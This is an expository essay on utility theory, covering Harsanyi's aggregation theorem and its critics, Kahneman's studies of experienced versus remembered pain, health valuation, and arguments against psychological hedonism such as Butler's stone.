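None of the premises involves adding people's utilities together, so the sum in the conclusion is surprising. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain where it comes from with an example about fruit. For both Ann and Bob, a banana is best and a coconut is worst, so we can give a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0 for each of them. Let Ann's utility for an apple be 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry 0.8. On a separate scale, let overall goodness be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to know how good it is overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

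Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its outcomes. Since two coconuts count for 0, this means that

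½ × (apple and strawberry) = ½ × (Ann's apple alone) + ½ × (Bob's strawberry alone)

where "alone" means that the other person gets a coconut. Doubling both sides gives the sum.

The values on the right depend on the individual utilities. Ann's apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob has a coconut either way, so her apple alone is worth 0.6 times as much as her banana alone. If a banana for either of them alone is worth 0.5 overall, then her apple is worth 0.3, his strawberry is worth 0.4, and the two together are worth 0.7. The premises would also allow 0.9 for Ann's banana and 0.1 for Bob's, so we need a further assumption of impartiality to get equal weights.

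In another argument, from 1953, Harsanyi imagines an observer who chooses between societies without knowing who she will be, and who thinks she is equally likely to be any member. When she imagines being a particular person, she ranks prospects as that person does. In the square-root example, the two policies would give her a choice between a guaranteed 36 and an even chance of 100 or 0, and she would take the 36. This argument closely connects utility as a measure of value with utility as the thing pursued, because it measures social value by what a rational person would pursue for herself if she didn't know who she would be.

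The aggregation theorem implies the same ranking of the two policies. Suppose we toss a coin to decide which person gets 100 and which gets 0. Each then has an even chance of 100 or 0, which is worse for each than getting 36 for certain, so the equal policy is better than the toss. If the two people count equally, the toss has two equally good outcomes, and by the second premise it is exactly as good as either. The unequal policy is one of these outcomes, so the equal policy is better than the unequal one.

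Anyone who ranks policies by total well-being in this example must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the coin instead decides whether both people get 100 or both get 0. The expected total of well-being is 100, compared with 72 under the equal policy, but the toss is worse for both people. So if Harsanyi's premises are true, the economist in the example chose the right policy, and his only mistake was calling his 12 a total of well-being.

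Some philosophers and economists reject one of the premises. Peter Diamond objected to the second in 1967, and his objection applies to the coin toss that decides who gets 100. Tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the 100 to one person, because it gives both people a chance, but the second premise implies that it is no better. Wlodek Rabinowicz would reject the third. Broome finds all three premises plausible at first sight and says that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which premise is false.

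### What the sum is a sum of

Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians claim that overall goodness is the sum of people's well-being, but Harsanyi proved only that it is a sum of their expectational utilities. Sen thought these utilities were obviously important for predicting people's choices under uncertainty, but saw no reason why we must use them whenever we discuss welfare. In 1986 he complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could make its conclusion utilitarian.

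Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate this objection from a related one by the economist John Weymark. Weymark argued in 1991 that the sum has no significance in itself, because it appears only when we choose to represent everyone by expectational utilities. In the fruit example, we could square the individual numbers, so that Ann's apple scores 0.36 and Bob's strawberry 0.64. The squared numbers still rank the options in the same order for each person. The overall value is still 0.7, but it is now half the sum of the square roots of the individual scores. The formula is therefore no longer a weighted sum of those scores, even though what is better for each person and better overall hasn't changed.

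Harsanyi replied to Sen that someone who accepts the premises will always choose the policy with the greatest weighted sum of these utilities, and so will act as a good utilitarian. He said that refusing to call the utilities welfare would be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This assumes that a person who maximizes such a sum is a utilitarian, which Sen disputes. But Harsanyi was right that the dispute matters less than it seems to. Two people who accept his premises, and agree about which gambles are better for whom and how to weigh one person against another, will agree about every policy and can disagree only about how to describe the policies they choose.

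The description matters to moral philosophers because it separates utilitarianism from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian might measure the value of a distribution by adding up the square roots of people's well-being, which is how the equal policy won by 12 to 10. In this formula the same curve that makes risk to one person's well-being bad also makes inequality between people bad. Broome finds this match remarkable, since inequality raises questions of fairness and one person's risk does not. But the match follows from the theorem, and he concludes that Harsanyi's premises are by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism, unless expectational utility measures well-being. If it does, the curve becomes a straight line and the prioritarian's sum is the same as the utilitarian's. Broome criticizes the philosophers Michael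 Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who argued against prioritarianism in 2009, for using "utility" to mean how well a person's life is going while also taking it to be expectational. This usage assumes that expectational utility measures well-being, and the whole dispute depends on whether it does.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to give Harsanyi's sum the independent content that Sen asked for. They imagine a utilitarian like Bentham, who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, under some technical conditions, each person's welfare must then be a rescaling of her expectational utility, as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires.

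The square-root example shows why: total well-being is higher under the unequal policy, but the premises imply that the equal policy is better, so no ranking can respect both. A different nonlinear scale would produce a conflict in another case. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only that their proof answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, and it answers that charge well. But it does not show that welfare and expectational utility agree. A utilitarian who has an independent measure of welfare, and who thinks that risk to welfare is bad for people, can reply that her ranking cannot be extended in the way they suppose.

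### Whether well-being has a scale of its own

Broome, who made the charge of confusion, also offers what he considers a better defence of Harsanyi. He suggests that calling one quantity of well-being greater than another plausibly means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other, as we do when we judge gambles, for example. Suppose 36 for certain is better for a woman than an even chance of 100 or 0. Then the possible loss from 36 to 0 counts for more than the equally likely gain from 36 to 100, so perhaps we should say that the loss is larger. Repeating this comparison across many gambles gives us her expectational utility.

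Broome says this argument is weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse only because risk is bad. Harsanyi's theorem makes it stronger. Given the theorem's premises, the same utilities also determine how gains and losses count between different people in cases where nobody faces risk. The step from 0 to 36 outweighs the step from 36 to 100 both when one woman considers a gamble and when we decide which of two people to help. Someone who still says the second step is the larger amount of well-being has to explain what she means by "larger". Reviewing work by Sen in the London Review of Books, Broome doubted that there is any useful distinction here between the size of a person's gain and how much it should count.

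Broome does not claim that this settles the matter. A prioritarian can answer that a benefit may count for more either because it is bigger or because the person who gets it is worse off. But to separate these two reasons, she needs a measure of the benefit's size that does not depend on how much it counts, and Broome thinks she must supply one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

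The philosopher Hilary Greaves takes the defence further in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2016), where she argues that Sen and Weymark were asking a question with no definite content. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger. But if one has sides twice as long as the other's, it has four times the face area and eight times the volume, and the ordinary use of "big" doesn't determine whether it is two, four or eight times as big. "Mass" was similar in Newton's physics. The theory of relativity distinguishes two quantities that each fit some of what Newtonians said about mass, and there may be no fact about which of them they meant. Textbook writers reasonably pick one and define the word accordingly.

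Greaves suggests that "well-being" was in much the same state before the 1940s. People could often say which of two lives was better for the person living it, and could roughly compare some gains, agreeing for instance that $100 does more for someone very poor than for someone comfortably off. But this usage did not determine one exact scale. Harsanyi could therefore make the word more precise by letting well-being rise in step with expectational utility, and then prove, from his premises, that utilitarianism in this sense is true. He should have said he was doing this. Greaves also concedes that Harsanyi proved only a weighted version of utilitarianism, since utilities constructed separately for Ann and for Bob have no common unit.

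Her reply would fail if the word already referred to some other scale, so she considers some candidates. If well-being is pleasure, we could count the steps of happiness between one state and another, provided there are only finitely many. Or neuroscientists might find that happiness depends on something with a natural scale, such as how fast certain neurons fire. Finally, health, housing, education and so on might each contribute independently to how good a life is, and the trade-offs between them would then fix a scale. But they do not seem to be independent, since a house with many stairs is worth less to someone who can hardly walk.

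Greaves doubts that either of the physical scales is what people meant. A count of steps might not track how much a change matters. There might be far more steps between two very happy states than between two unhappy ones, even if people would ordinarily call the two pairs equally far apart. A scale derived from gambles at least begins with judgements about what is better for someone. She calls this part of her argument inconclusive and accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to a scale such as the count of steps.

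The square-root example assumed a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on gambles. If steps of pleasure provide one, the figures of 36 and 100 are meaningful, and the economist who added up utilities got the total wrong. If nothing provides one, utility has nothing to be the square root of. Greaves's proposal would then be a sensible way to use the word, but it would make Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition. We could no longer cite it as a discovery about risk, and anyone who thinks risk to happiness is bad would have to state that view in terms of happiness.

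Even if we accept the proposal, it does not quite give Harsanyi one function for both jobs. Broome and Greaves construct a person's utility from which gambles are better for her, whereas Harsanyi constructed it from which gambles she prefers. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he derives the utilities that matter for ethics from informed preferences, those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. But suppose a woman knows all the facts and takes the even chance of 100 or 0 out of bravado, although the certain 36 is better for her. The utility function that represents her preferences puts 36 less than halfway from 0 to 100, while the one that represents her good puts it more than halfway.

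## Whether people prefer what is good for them

The woman who gambles out of bravado knows which option is better for her and prefers the other one. To find out how often people prefer what is worse for them, we need a measure of their well-being that is not based on their choices. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that we can get one by recording people's pleasure and pain as they feel them.

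### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain a person feels while living through the outcome, which is roughly what Bentham meant.

Their first example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

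Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. The first was that nobody can measure a feeling. Kahneman and colleagues answer that psychologists have long measured sensations of loudness and warmth, which are just as private. People's reports of how pleasant a sugar solution is, or how painful a shock is, vary systematically with the strength of the stimulus, and the pattern is much the same from person to person. The second reason was that a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever gives her the most of it, so economists can learn what they need from her choices. Testing this second claim requires a way to measure feelings.

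A rating of one moment is not yet a measure of an outcome, because outcomes take time. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call the pleasure or pain of a moment instant utility, and they derive the total utility of an episode from it by three conditions:

1. Adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant does not change the total.
2. Making some moments better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

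They prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a function that assigns 0 to neutral moments and never falls as *u* rises. The total is the area between the curve and the neutral line, with pain counting as negative.

The ratings only have to put moments in order and mark the neutral point. Judgements about whole episodes then determine how far each moment is from neutral. If one minute of pain rated 8 is exactly as bad as three minutes rated 4, then the first pain's value on *v* must be three times as far below zero as the second's. Duration sets the scale here, as odds did in measuring how much a woman likes coffee. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the intuition behind adding up moments with a course of painful daily injections, where having nine instead of seven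 means the pain of two more.

It follows that the order of the moments makes no difference. An apparent counterexample is that a strenuous afternoon walk is worth less to someone who played tennis all morning. *Back to Bentham?* replies that she will enjoy the walk less, so her ratings during it already include the effect of the tennis. This reply covers every effect of order that a person feels. But anyone who thinks a life that improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse, whether or not anyone feels the difference, will still reject the third condition. The paper doesn't claim that pleasure is all that matters, and it applies its theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant test.

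### Choosing the longer pain

Adding pain to the end of an episode can only lower its total utility. But people looking back on an episode seem to judge it mainly by its worst and last moments. In an early experiment, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people ratings of discomfort that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of its worst and last ratings (6 versus 8).

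In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would make the same mistake with their own pain. They paid 32 male students at the University of California $10 each for an hour. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. Each student turned a knob to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14. The readings at 60 seconds were almost the same in the two trials, at 8.44 and 8.34, and they fell by 2.65 points on average during the last 30 seconds of the long trial.

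The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. If they had all acted to minimize their pain, nobody would have chosen it. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by two points or more at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the knob, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

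Most of the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they said, on average, that it had caused less discomfort overall. That cannot be right if it contained all the pain of the short trial and another half minute of pain. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students disliked their memory of the long trial less and trusted that memory, which seems the best explanation. *Back to Bentham?* later considered whether they wanted to test themselves or enjoy the relief afterwards, and found no support for either idea. The students took their hands out as soon as they could, and their relief was greater after the short trial. In other experiments, people who saw hypothetical versions of the two trials side by side almost always picked the shorter. A student who wants to avoid pain and relies on his memory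 will choose the long trial, so the result does not show that he wants anything other than to avoid pain.

The experiment is small, and the pain in it was brief and mild. A similar experiment with unpleasant sounds had the same result, and its participants did not learn to choose better over ten choices. It is less certain how much the last moment matters. *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* (2020) describes a trial in which 47 people had two minutes of easier exercise added to the end of an exercise test. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in the breathlessness they later recalled, and adding their final breathlessness to the calculation explained no more. The way people's memories of an experience differ from the sum of its moments may therefore depend on the kind of experience.

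### Colonoscopies

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied this question in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, at a hospital in Toronto. Patients rated their pain every minute. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, and some took more than an hour. Patients' judgments of the whole procedure afterwards had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and final ratings, and of 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

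In a follow-up randomized trial, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman assigned 682 outpatients to either a normal examination or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients were not told which version they were having.

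| | Normal | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Average pain during it (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended version left a milder memory, as the theory predicted. But the trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people remember more pain as less, because the two groups seem to have had about the same total pain. Intensity and length were almost uncorrelated, so we can estimate each group's total by multiplying the two averages, which gives about 99 for the normal group and 97 for the extended group. The extra time cannot have reduced anyone's total pain, so the near-tie presumably reflects small chance differences between the groups. The cold-water study avoids this problem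 because each student had both trials.

The effect on later behaviour is also uncertain. Over about five years, 53% of patients in one group and 48% in the other returned, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' histories, the reasons for their examinations and what the doctors had found, and even then the estimated increase in the odds of returning ranged from 2% to 96%.

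If the milder memory does bring patients back, the extra minute may be good for them, because a later colonoscopy can find a cancer in time. A patient's good includes more than the total utility of one morning in hospital. Doctors may then have to decide whether to lengthen a procedure for the sake of the memory. Broome (1996) took up this problem in *More pain or less?*, and Perrett (1999) argues in *Preferring more pain to less* that the findings pose no serious ethical dilemma. Kahneman and Fredrickson's team were less sure. Few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain whose only benefit was a better memory, but most who had been through both versions would probably ask for the longer one again. We usually give more weight to a choice made from experience, but in this case the experience has misled the patient.

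### Choice and predicted happiness

People in these studies chose badly because their memories were inaccurate. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) examined whether people even try to choose what will make them happiest. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options and asked respondents which one they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that leaves time for six.

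The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. But at the same level of predicted happiness, people tended to choose the option that promised more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. Agreement was lowest for the choices that students considered typical of important decisions in their lives.

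People in the survey also chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier, which suggests that some choose money without expecting more happiness from it. *Ecological Engineering*, by contrast, makes the common argument that people's strong preference for income is evidence that they expect it to make them happier, and says that they are largely wrong.

These choices were hypothetical, but *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) examined a real one. It surveyed American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, which helps determine where they will spend the next several years. The rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between prestige and other features of a post than the students' predictions of their own well-being did. *What Do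 People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between improvements in many aspects of life. Family well-being, financial security and health carried more weight in their choices than happiness or life satisfaction did.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that when people don't choose what they predict will make them happiest, researchers have misunderstood what they want. In another of the scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues used, a painter can earn $40,000 a year from work that nobody will appreciate until she is dead, or $60,000 as a graphic designer who leaves nothing behind. If she paints, and correctly expects to be less happy, she has made no error about happiness. Her answers are consistent with two explanations. A lasting body of work may be part of what makes her life go well, which the survey's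 measure leaves out, or she may be giving up some of her own good for the sake of art.

### Mistakes and commitments

A thirsty man who doesn't know that his drink is poisoned prefers drinking it to going without. He acts on this preference, although one might say that he doesn't really prefer the poisoned drink, because he wants a harmless one. If we count the preference he acts on, satisfying it is very bad for him. The students who held their hands in cold water also based their preference on a false belief, but theirs was about how much a past experience had hurt.

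Correcting people's beliefs would not make their preferences match their own good if they sometimes aim at something else. Amartya Sen made this point in "Rational Fools" (1977), where he criticized economists for using a single ranking to describe a person's interests, her choices and her idea of what should be done. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. A woman acts from sympathy if she tries to stop others being tortured because knowing about it makes her miserable. Her choice can still serve her own welfare, since helping them also makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if the knowledge does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it.

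Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair but, when asked, says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply would be a good one if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because then he would have been happier with it. But if he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, he has the apple he would have chosen and is still worse off than he would be with the large one.

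Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A soldier who dies to save her comrades has no time to benefit from her choice. Her case counts against the psychological hedonist's view that anyone who keeps a commitment gets something out of it, if only a clear conscience.

### Preference as evidence of well-being

Economists often use preferences to judge what is good for people, even though preferences can go wrong in both ways. Daniel Hausman, partly in work with Michael McPherson, justifies this without equating a person's good with getting what she prefers. He argues that her preferences are evidence of what is good for her when she is choosing for her own benefit and is a good judge of it. If she is choosing for her own benefit, she prefers what she believes is better for her, and if she is a good judge, that belief is probably true.

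A preference is evidence here in the same way as a doctor's opinion. A competent doctor's prediction that a patient will recover is a good reason to expect her recovery, though it does not cause it. We can also use the conditions to tell when we need other evidence. A woman's choice between two apples in a shop is usually good evidence, because she knows her own tastes and has nobody else to consider. The cold-water choices fail the second condition. A donation she makes out of commitment fails the first, as does her willingness to pay for the survival of a species she will never see.

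Economists can't tell whether people judge their own good well without knowing something about what that good is, but Hausman thinks they need much less than a theory of it. Everyone knows that pain, illness and loneliness are usually bad for people, and we can often tell that someone lacks a relevant fact. That is enough to recognize clear cases, though it won't help much with the painter.

The rival approach still holds that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, but it counts only some of them. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* examines a version by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who counts the preferences that a person has on her own behalf and that are informed in Harsanyi's sense. These conditions exclude both the poisoned drink and the donation from commitment. But the approach was originally attractive because anyone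 could infer a person's good from her choices, and the conditions remove much of that advantage, since nobody has observed what she would choose if she were fully informed.

Voorhoeve's own objection is that people's preferences change, even when they make no error. In his example, Paul has an artist's values. He could go to art school, keep those values and struggle as an artist, or go to business school, come to share a banker's values and succeed as a banker. Voorhoeve scores each life between 0 and 1 by the method of gambles, with 1 for the best life as Paul sees it and 0 for the worst.

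| | By the values he has now | By the values he would have in that life |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Successful banker | 0.3 | 1 |

Paul would be much better off as an artist if we judge both lives by his present values. He would be better off as a banker if we judge each life by the values he would have while living it. The first method ignores what the banker would sincerely say about his own life, while the second ignores Paul's present interest in what sort of person he becomes, which matters to him as his friendships and causes do. Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for another measure, perhaps a list of goods that people with many different values recognize. The case is less damaging on Hausman's view, which treats Paul's two sets of preferences like two experts who disagree. Their disagreement is inconvenient, but it does not imply that there are two contradictory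 facts about his good.

### Valuing states of health

Health services have to choose between these measures in practice. To compare treatments for different illnesses, many of them count quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with an illness counts as some fraction. The fractions usually come from people's preferences. One method uses the procedure that placed coffee between tea and water, with a complete cure and immediate death as the two ends. Someone who considers living with an imagined condition as good as an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death gives the condition a value of 0.8. In another method, someone who considers eight healthy years as good as ten with the condition also gives it 0.8.

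Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that the preferences people state about an imagined illness are unlikely to be a meaningful guide to what it is like to have it, and that economists should develop measures of experience instead. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two errors that explain why. People underestimate how much they would get used to a change in their circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Someone who imagines losing a leg thinks about the leg, while a person who lost one years ago spends most of the day thinking about other things. As an alternative, Kahneman and Sugden consider the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each.

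The choice of measure can change which patients receive treatment. Suppose a health service can afford to cure either a hundred people who have lost the use of a leg or a hundred people with depression, and that each cure lasts ten years.

| | Value from the public's choices | Value from patients' feelings | Gain per cure, by choices | Gain per cure, by feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the use of a leg | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 years | 1 year |
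| Depression | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 years | 6 years |

The service should treat the legs if it goes by the public's choices, and the depression if it goes by the patients' feelings.

Dolan and Kahneman make a strong case against relying on healthy people's guesses, but a weaker one against relying on patients' own preferences. A woman who lost the use of her leg ten years ago may feel about as cheerful as her neighbours and still be willing to give up a great deal to walk again. She is judging conditions she has lived with and thinking of her own good, so she meets Hausman's conditions better than almost anyone else. It would be strange to tell her that a cure is worth only one year in ten to her because her mood is good. Sen raises a similar worry about poverty. People deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small things and to want less, so both their feelings and their preferences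 may understate what they lack.

### Two replies from economists

Gul and Pesendorfer, who defend equating preference with choice in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, think economists don't need to measure feelings. When they say that a policy increases someone's welfare, they mean that she would choose it. Economists use such claims to explain, for instance, why an arrangement lasts when nobody would choose to change it. Gul and Pesendorfer object to economists who act as therapists and try to improve what people want, but not to psychologists who study happiness.

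Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that the claim that people maximize utility "is not a tautology; it can be proved false". They are right if utility means experienced utility. But Gul and Pesendorfer can accept every result of the cold-water study, because in their sense of utility the students who chose the long trial simply preferred it. This usage is consistent, and it may be enough for predicting what people will buy. But the fact that something increases a person's "welfare" in this sense gives a health service no reason to provide it. To get from "she would choose it" to "we should provide it", one has to add either that people choose what is good for them or that we should respect their choices whether or not they do. The experiments cast doubt on the first of these claims.

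The economist Robert Sugden defends the second. He wrote with Kahneman about using experienced utility in policy, but he is better known for arguing that economists should not override people's preferences, even inconsistent ones. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists try to work out what they would choose without error, and then steer them towards it. Sugden replies that psychology gives us no reason to believe that people have an error-free chooser with settled preferences inside them. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. He thinks economists should advise citizens about their common interests rather than advise an imagined ruler who looks after them.

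Sugden is right that a measure of someone's good does not give anyone else the authority to act on it. Equally, respecting a person's choice does not require believing that it is best for them. A doctor can let a patient have the longer procedure because the decision is the patient's, while still believing, on good evidence, that the shorter one would hurt less, and can say so before the patient decides. Respect for choice helps less when no single person's choice will settle the matter. A health service with a fixed budget must rank treatments for people who want different things, and whichever ranking it adopts, some of them will go without a treatment they would have chosen.

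## Pleasure and satisfaction as the thing pursued

The painter who expects to be less happy and paints anyway seems to want something other than her own happiness. According to an old argument, this is impossible:

1. Every voluntary act springs from some desire of the agent's own.
2. Fulfilling a desire satisfies the person who has it.
3. So in every voluntary act, the agent aims at her own satisfaction.

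The conclusion is a form of psychological egoism, the view that each person ultimately pursues only her own good. It is also a form of psychological hedonism if satisfaction is a kind of pleasure. Either way, generosity looks like an indirect way of pleasing oneself. Some philosophers have tried to derive a moral theory from this psychology. Sidgwick, in *Pleasure and Desire* (1872), describes Mill as arguing that because each man naturally seeks his own happiness, he ought to seek other people's happiness.

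The first premise is harmless if "desire" covers everything that moves a person. We then know whose desire it is, but not what the desire is for. When a woman gives her coat to a shivering stranger, the desire is hers, and it is a desire for him to be warm.

One problem is that "satisfies" has two meanings. A desire can be satisfied in the sense that what the person wants comes about, whether or not she feels anything. A man who wants his grandchildren to finish school may get what he wants after he is dead. Satisfaction can also mean a feeling. The second premise is true by definition if it is about fulfilment. If it is about the feeling, it is often true, but there are exceptions, such as the soldier who dies for her comrades and anyone who has got what they wanted and been disappointed.

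The conclusion doesn't follow on either reading. Even if a warm feeling followed every fulfilled desire, that would show that people aim at the feeling only if they aim at whatever regularly follows from success, and they don't. A man who walks to work every day wears out his shoes, but he doesn't walk in order to wear them out. If "satisfaction" only means fulfilment, then to say that the woman aims at the satisfaction of her desire is just to say that she wants the stranger to be warm. It also couldn't be the only thing she wanted, because someone whose sole desire was that her desires be fulfilled would have nothing in particular to pursue.

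### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a different objection in a sermon published in 1726. He argued that we could get no pleasure "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone" unless we already had an appetite for food. Or suppose a woman is delighted to hear that her brother has passed his exams. The news would not have pleased her if she had not already wanted him to pass, so her pleasure depends on her desire for his success.

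Not every pleasure depends on a prior desire. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, mentions cool breezes and colourful sunsets, which can please people who had not wanted them. He therefore takes Butler's premise to be that some pleasures occur because a person gets something she already wanted, and could not occur otherwise.

Philosophers long believed that this refuted hedonism. Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism is a claim about why they want it. For example, a man might take up cricket because his friends seem to enjoy it so much. After a few weeks he badly wants his team to win, and he is delighted when it does. As Butler would expect, his delight depends on that desire. But he acquired the desire for the sake of the pleasure he expected.

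The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to rule this out in 1751 by arguing that nobody can expect pleasure from a thing until she wants it, because until then it would not please her. Tilley replies that we can expect pleasure from something because a person we trust tells us we will enjoy it, or because it resembles things we have enjoyed. He also rejects a weaker version of the argument, in which only a well-supported expectation has to come after the desire. Someone who has enjoyed a dozen similar things has strong evidence that she will enjoy the next one before she wants it.

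A more extreme hedonism holds that every desire is really a desire for pleasure, so "I want a new watch" is a loose way of saying "I want the pleasure I connect with owning a new watch". Butler's argument will put most people off this view, because they take the words "desire for a watch" at face value. A convinced believer doesn't, and so has no reason to accept the premise as Butler meant it. Tilley notes that it is hard to find anyone who has clearly defended this version in print. The more plausible hedonist agrees that people want watches and their brothers' success, but adds that they want these things only for the pleasure they expect from them.

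Tilley argues that Butler's premise is still useful against this hedonist. If the premise is true, the pleasure we usually feel when we get what we want is no evidence that pleasure was what we basically wanted all along. It would be evidence if hedonism were the best explanation of that pleasure. But Butler's premise explains much of it more simply: we enjoy getting these things because we wanted them, whatever made us want them.

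G. E. Moore makes a related point about causes in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). The thought of a glass of port may give a man a pleasant feeling, which may help to make him want the port. But he wants the port, not the feeling, which he already has. So even if pleasure helps to cause every desire, it doesn't follow that any desire is for pleasure.

A hedonist can still claim that people want other things only because they expect pleasure from them. This psychological claim implies that a person who stops expecting pleasure from a thing will stop wanting it. The cricket follower might well lose interest if he became sure he would never enjoy another match. It is harder to believe that the woman would stop wanting her brother to pass if she learned she would never hear the result.

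### Piper's distinctions

In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper separates two easily confused questions: whether someone wants a thing only for the happiness it brings, and whether the thing and the happiness go together. She uses "utility" in its classical sense of happiness, pleasure or felt satisfaction. An end may be constitutive of utility (part of it) or instrumental to utility (productive of it). Piper says each relation can hold "structurally" (in fact) or "intentionally" (in the agent's mind).

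| | In fact | In the agent's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Certain ends always occur together and together make up her happiness | To want the end is to want happiness |
| Instrumental | Happiness is a separate result of the end | She wants the end only if she believes that it results in happiness |

Piper suggests that deep friendships may always come with happiness, in which case they are part of it. But a man could still cultivate such friendships only because they make him happy, and he would drop his friends if they stopped doing so. He would be treating friendship as instrumental to happiness even though it is in fact constitutive of it.

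Piper claims that classical utility theory puts everyone in this man's position. Because the theory makes maximizing utility the ultimate end, it treats everything else people pursue as chosen for the utility it yields, including what they say they pursue for its own sake. Piper thinks this is bad common-sense psychology and cites Butler. Acting with integrity may be gratifying, but people sometimes try to do it when they expect no gratification.

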